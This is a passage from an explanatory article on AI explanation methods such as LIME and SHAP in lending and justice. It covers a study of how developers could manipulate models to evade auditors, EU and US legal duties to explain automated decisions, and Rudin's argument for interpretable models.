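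The study did not use LIME or SHAP, but it has implications for both. If a lender searches until it finds a model that refuses someone because of her short credit history, SHAP can correctly attribute the refusal to that history. The explanation would not reveal the other models or why the lender rejected them.

The same problem can affect evidence about responsibility for harm. In a study of California wildfires, the reference model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme fire growth to climate change, while similarly accurate models gave estimates from −11% to 48%. Extra accuracy checks narrowed the range to between 1% and 32%, but a defendant could still use the lower estimates to minimise its share of responsibility.

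#### What disclosure would reveal

Chou and colleagues also worked out which manipulations an auditor could identify with increasing access.

| What the auditor has | Edited model | Model chosen from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Not identified | Not identified |
| The above, plus queries to the model | Not identified | Not identified |
| The above, plus training data and code | Identified | Not identified |
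| The above, plus a search plan registered in advance | Identified | Identified |

The table is based on reasoning about each kind of access, not on trials with human auditors. It assumes that developers will describe their work vaguely but avoid outright lies, which could bring penalties. Under that assumption, an auditor with the training code can detect an edited model, because running the code produces a different one. The auditor can't detect that the developer searched for a model, because the chosen model does come from the disclosed code.

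The researchers then classified 54 laws, guidelines and standards, along with 11 court rulings. They found the material partly with a language model and reviewed it by hand. Every sector required some documentation, and most allowed regulators or courts to request more. None required developers to register a plan in advance.

They recommend registering the plan for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in a trial. This is less practical for a credit model that changes every few months, so they recommend keeping dated versions to ensure that a dispute concerns the model that made the decision rather than a more convenient replacement. Such records are much better evidence of responsible conduct than an attribution, although a careful lender can still build a bad model.

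### What the law requires

#### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include systems for judging creditworthiness. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

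The article does not name LIME, SHAP or any other method. A list of attributions alone would probably not be enough, because it does not describe the system's role. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant should learn how the officer used the score.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. Its official text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the main rules on Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 but does not postpone or amend Article 86. Provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so Article 86 formally applies.

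Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them do not yet apply. The Act will also generally exempt a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. A bank that makes no significant change to the design of its credit model could therefore remain outside these rules for years.

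A company can be fined for giving a national authority a misleading explanation. The fine is up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, and it applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given in reply to a request. The provision does not cover misleading an applicant, though member states can set other penalties for breaches of the Act.

#### The GDPR

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides that right for many automated decisions. Its Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in fully automated decisions.

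The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every computing step would not be enough.

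The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is closer to rerunning the model with a changed entry than to a SHAP attribution, which compares her with background cases. The Court neither required nor approved LIME or SHAP. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

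#### US credit notices

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit, either in the refusal notice or on request. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.

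The commentary also gives lenders two ways to choose reasons from a scorecard. They can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for credit history and 10 for savings. If the averages are 45 and 30 for all applicants, and 40 and 35 for those who only just passed, her largest shortfall is in credit history by the first method and in savings by the second.

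For a simple additive scorecard, marginal SHAP with all applicants as background data gives the same shortfalls as the first method. This does not hold for a complex model with interactions, and the commentary does not name SHAP. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy. It also said that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons.

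Recent federal action has focused more on unequal outcomes than on notices. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to deprioritise enforcement against practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group. In November 2025, the Bureau proposed removing liability for such effects from Regulation B. How much unequal outcomes matter under the Act therefore depends on the final rule. Neither measure removed the duty to give accurate reasons.

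### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use models simple enough to understand directly instead of explaining complex ones. She points out that an explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader may not know which. She also disputes that complex models are generally more accurate, especially on tabular data with meaningful features.

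One of her examples is a short rule list for predicting rearrest, which is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. The list predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Readers can see that it uses sex and age without needing an explanation method. A defendant can also check whether the court recorded his offences correctly.

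Rudin's proposal is the strongest alternative to LIME and SHAP for credit and criminal justice, where much of the data is tabular. A model with few parameters also leaves less room for the edits that Chou and colleagues describe. But readable rules can still be unfair or rely on proxies, and a lender could still search for a readable model that produces the decision it wants. The lender also has to make its decisions with those rules, since a fair-looking surrogate would prove nothing about the real model. The proposal is harder to apply to images and text, where a single pixel or word often means little by itself.

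### Explanations as a duty to the person affected

People can also be owed an explanation even if it doesn't prove that a model is fair. An audit of 10,000 decisions could find no gap between groups while one applicant's file contains someone else's default. She is the person most likely to spot the mistake, but only if the lender tells her that the default affected its decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court linked the right to information to a person's ability to challenge an automated decision.

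This argument does not treat the explanation as evidence about the whole model, but it still requires the explanation to be accurate. An applicant who receives a plausible but false reason may spend months correcting the wrong problem. SHAP or LIME can help the lender identify candidate reasons. The lender should then check them by changing the relevant entries and rerunning the version of the model that refused her. It could then give her an answer as specific as "without this default, the model would have approved your application".
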